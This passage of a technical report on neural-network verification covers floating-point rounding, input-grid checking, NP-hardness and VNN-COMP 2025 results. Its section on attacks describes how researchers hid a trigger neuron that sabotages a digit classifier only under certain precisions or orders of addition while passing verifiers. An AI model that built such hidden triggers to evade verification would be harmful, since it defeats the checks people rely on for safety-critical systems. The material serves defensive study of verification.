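It also doesn't rule out guarantees that use knowledge about the reference as well as data. If an engineer can prove a limit on how fast the solver's answer changes with its input, each run also gives information about nearby inputs, and the different solver in the example is no longer possible. A checker that uses the solver's equations can also bound the error at a single input. These guarantees fail if the limit or the equations are wrong.

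## Do proofs hold for the program that runs, at the sizes in use?

A limit proved from a network's formula can fail on the computer that runs the network, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic while the computer rounds after almost every operation. Critics of network verification raise this problem and also doubt that proofs are possible for networks much larger than the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network.

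### Why the running program is a different function

Most computers store a number as a limited count of digits and an exponent, a format called floating point. The 64-bit version keeps about 16 decimal digits and the 32-bit version about 7. Above 2⁵³, roughly 9 quadrillion, the 64-bit version has no room for odd numbers, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. The order of additions can then change the result. Working from left to right,

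1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ = 2

2⁵³ + 1 + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

A neuron may add up hundreds of numbers, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes together. On some machines, this order can change from one run to the next.

Careful verifiers already allow for their own rounding by computing a lower limit, rounded down, and an upper limit, rounded up, for every sum. This makes the proof correct for the exact formula, but it may not hold for the program that runs. A verifier that adds the numbers in the first order correctly finds that the formula gives exactly 2, but a program that adds them in the second order still outputs 0. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the program would still round.

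In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if the bounds it computes contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. They prove that the usual methods, including interval bounds and linear relaxation, are not practically sound in general when the order of additions is unknown.

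### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard used numerical error to find inputs that make verifier-approved networks fail. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

Szász and colleagues built a more general attack. They took a network that reads handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy and added a neuron whose weights resemble the sums above, so its output depends on the precision or the order of additions. In certain environments, this neuron switches on a hidden mechanism that changes the predicted digit. One sabotaged network kept its full accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic but fell to 0.11% in 32-bit, and another did the reverse.

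The outputs of three more networks depended on the order of additions. Szász and colleagues ran these networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, two processor types (CPU and GPU), and two batch sizes (one and ten images). They then tried ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the first 100 test images.

| What triggers the sabotage | Environments where it was triggered | Verifier configurations that missed it |
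|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With one library on a graphics processor, the network in the second row got 0.11% of digits right when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. An engineer who tested it only in batches of ten would not have discovered that it failed on single images.

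These networks are deliberate sabotage, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce weights of 9 quadrillion. The result therefore matters most to a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier. In an honest network, rounding differences are usually small, and a standard result from numerical analysis limits them for every order at once. If a neuron adds n terms tᵢ, then, as long as no number becomes too large or too small for the format,

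|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ n · u · Σ|tᵢ|

where u is the relative rounding error, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 166 terms whose sizes add up to 100, the limit is 0.001. A verifier could widen its limits by this amount at every neuron. For the hardest of the sabotaged networks, the extra width at the added neuron would be more than 1,000, so the verifier would correctly fail to prove the property. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the exact worst order is intractable, but a proof with some margin to spare needs only a loose limit.

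Small differences matter when an answer is close to a limit, and in ACAS Xu the two best scores are often very close. A similar problem came up in the annual competition for network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another, which the organizers had not noticed in earlier years. They scored the tools twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one in a million.

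### Matching the proof to the program

If the deployed program always adds in one known order, a verifier that follows the same order, precision and rounding rules gives limits that hold for that program. Szász and colleagues point this out but don't offer such a verifier. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, claim that its limits stay valid under floating-point arithmetic, but Szász and colleagues did not attack it. Any such proof may no longer hold if an engineer changes the processor, the library or the batch size.

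Engineers also compress networks to low-precision arithmetic to save memory and time, which changes the function the network computes. If weights are stored in 64ths, a weight of 0.3 becomes 19/64, or about 0.297, and a proof about the original network no longer applies. One option is to prove that the compressed network's outputs stay close to the original's, as with a student network and its teacher. The difference between them uses up some of the margin by which the original was proved to meet its requirement.

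The other option is to verify the compressed network directly. Low precision can help because adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the available memory. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as a promising route to practical soundness because its rounding error has a known limit.

Checked proofs address a different fault, bugs in the verifier. Suppose that in one case of the search, a neuron's output y is at most 3x, x is at most 2, and a violation would need y to be at least 7. The verifier can supply the multiplier 3 for the limit on x. A small separate program then multiplies and adds, finds that y is at most 6, and confirms that no violation is possible in that case. It also confirms that the verifier covered both the active and the inactive case of every neuron it split. The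 program doesn't need to search, and it can use exact fractions. The multiplier plays the same role as the price that proves a power schedule nearly optimal.

Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. The record grows with the number of cases, so it may be very long. If the proof describes the exact formula, the checker confirms a fact about that formula, which still differs from the running program.

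### Running the network on every input

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, round each input to a grid before it reaches the network, then run the network on every grid point instead of analyzing the formula. Bak and Tran later also rounded inputs to a grid in their search for collisions.

The test used collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. The input grid had 32 distances, 41 values for each of two angles and 4 for each of two speeds, which makes 860,672 combinations.

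| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 of 50 neurons | 7 of 100 neurons |
| Time to run all 860,672 inputs, one processor core | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| Time for the verifier ReluVal to check one property, several cores | 0.622 s | 171 s |
| Grid points where the advisory matches the table's | 96.87% | 98.54% |

One pass over the grid is enough to check any number of properties. The property that ReluVal checked concerns only 60 grid points, and checking them took 0.002 seconds. Rounding the inputs adds about 2% to the network's running time. To check a property over a region of inputs, the engineer has to include every grid point that an input in that region could round to. For example, if the region starts at a distance of 2,000 feet and the nearest grid point is 1,950, that point needs checking too.

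Floating-point arithmetic casts no doubt on the results if the program run on the grid is the one that will fly, or an exact simulation of it. Jia and Rinard ran their networks on many inputs at a time, and the experiments on sabotaged networks show that batch size can affect the results. Running the inputs one at a time, at a tenth of a millisecond each, would take about a minute and a half, so an engineer could easily do it on the aircraft's computer and repeat it after every hardware change.

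The method suits control functions with few inputs, because the original table already has a grid. Looking up the nearest grid point also worked well in simulations of collision avoidance. Like a table of corrections, the method quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. It is also unsuitable where rounding the inputs would make the answers too inaccurate.

### Why exact verification is hard in the worst case

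Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but finding one can be as hard as solving a large family of problems with no known fast general method. The 2025 competition included networks built from one of these problems, in which the solver has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", holds.

To turn the puzzle into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron

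ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the clause fails, which happens only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and otherwise outputs 0. With one such neuron for each clause, their sum is 0 exactly when every clause holds. The inputs could also be fractions, so two more neurons for each variable x compute

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

which is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere between. Asking whether some input makes both sums 0 is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, including those with 100 variables and 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

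Some problems can be easy even when the worst case is hard. Three tools settled all 100 puzzles in the competition, though PyRAT proved that there was no solution for only 9 of the 50 puzzles that have none.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) explain in *When to Trust AI* that incomplete verification methods, which may return "unknown" instead of a definite answer, scale better than complete ones. They still consider certification so resource-intensive that they recommend it mainly where safety or security is at stake.

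### What current tools can settle

Seven tools competed in 2025. The organizers allowed at most six hours for all the problems in one benchmark, which left about two minutes for each ACAS Xu property and 100 seconds for many image problems. The table gives the share of problems that the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved or refuted.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
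| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Artificial two-input networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Image generators joined to a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| AC power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
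| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

Verifying ACAS Xu has become much faster. Reluplex needed about 110 hours for 41 proofs of one property, while three tools now settle all 186 problems within 116 seconds each. The choice of tool matters more on power flow problems, where PyRAT settled 56.5% and another verifier, NNV, settled 24.6%.

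The percentages aren't a fair ranking of difficulty, because each benchmark's designers chose the problems. For the image classifiers and transformers in the sixth and seventh rows, they removed problems that a simple method could prove. In some of the VGG16 problems, only one pixel changes.

The tools also gave wrong or unsupported answers. With the small tolerance, the organizers counted 20 from CORA, 19 from NNV, 17 from NeuralSAT, 2 from PyRAT and none from α,β-CROWN. SobolBox had 437, but it works by sampling, and its developer describes its positive answers as unsound. NNV's 19 were all on the CIFAR-100 classifiers, probably because it has a method for large networks that gives only statistical guarantees.

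One benchmark contained 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample. CORA wrongly reported 18 of them as proved, and NeuralSAT 12. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team designed the benchmark. Even from a tool that settles thousands of problems correctly, a single unchecked "proved" result is weak evidence for a component whose failure could kill someone. Confirmation by a second tool or a checked proof would make that evidence much stronger.

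### Inputs and smoothness matter more than size

α,β-CROWN settled a smaller share of the problems for the vision transformers than for VGG16, even though the transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters. Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify because it mainly affects how long it takes to calculate bounds once. If a verifier splits the input region into boxes, doubling the parameters very roughly doubles the time for each box.

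The number of boxes depends on how many inputs there are and how steeply the output changes. If the output changes twice as fast, each box may have to be half as wide in every direction. That takes 4 times as many boxes with 2 inputs, 128 times as many with 7, and about a million times as many with 20. A proof can take a long time even with few inputs, as in the comparison of student and teacher networks for the chaotic Lorenz system, which had only three and took 89 hours.

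Other verifiers split neurons instead of inputs, and for them the difficulty depends on how many neurons can switch within the region. The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how the network represents it. If z is always positive, ReLU(z) never switches and simply equals z, which we can also write as

z = ReLU(z − 5) − ReLU(5 − z) + 5

If z ranges from 3 to 7, this version has two neurons that do switch. The Relusplitter benchmark makes networks harder to verify in this general way without changing what they compute. On a set that mixes such networks with their originals, α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of the problems and the next best tool settled 35%. Training can instead produce networks that are easier to verify.

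### Which surrogates are within reach

An engineer can check every possible input on the program that will run if the control function has about five inputs and tolerates rounding. Proofs over a whole region of inputs are also practical for small networks that imitate a few written equations, such as those Mathiesen and colleagues tested with up to seven inputs. Proofs for networks that imitate simplified power flow can handle more inputs because the equations they are checked against are linear.

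For networks with hundreds of inputs, current tools can usually prove properties only near chosen points. This is true of the Airbus stress networks, which have 216 inputs and 330 hidden neurons. It is also true of the competition's networks for AC power flow, where the task is to check whether small changes to one known pattern of demand could cause a large violation.

Neural operators, which take a whole field of values as input, often have millions of parameters. Their size alone would not rule out a proof, given the results for VGG16. But a proof that a picture keeps its label when a few pixels change is far weaker than a proof that a predicted temperature field matches the solver's for every possible heat source. The temperature proof would need bounds over thousands of inputs and bounds on the solver, which current tools are far from able to provide for an industrial simulation.

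An engineer can sometimes reduce the number of inputs that a proof has to cover. Each image generator in the competition turns five numbers into a picture, and a second network estimates a distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs. Three tools settled every problem, although the networks had up to 68 million parameters. An engineer could also describe a heat source by its position, width and strength, and attempt a proof over those few numbers. The proof would cover only heat sources that those numbers can describe.
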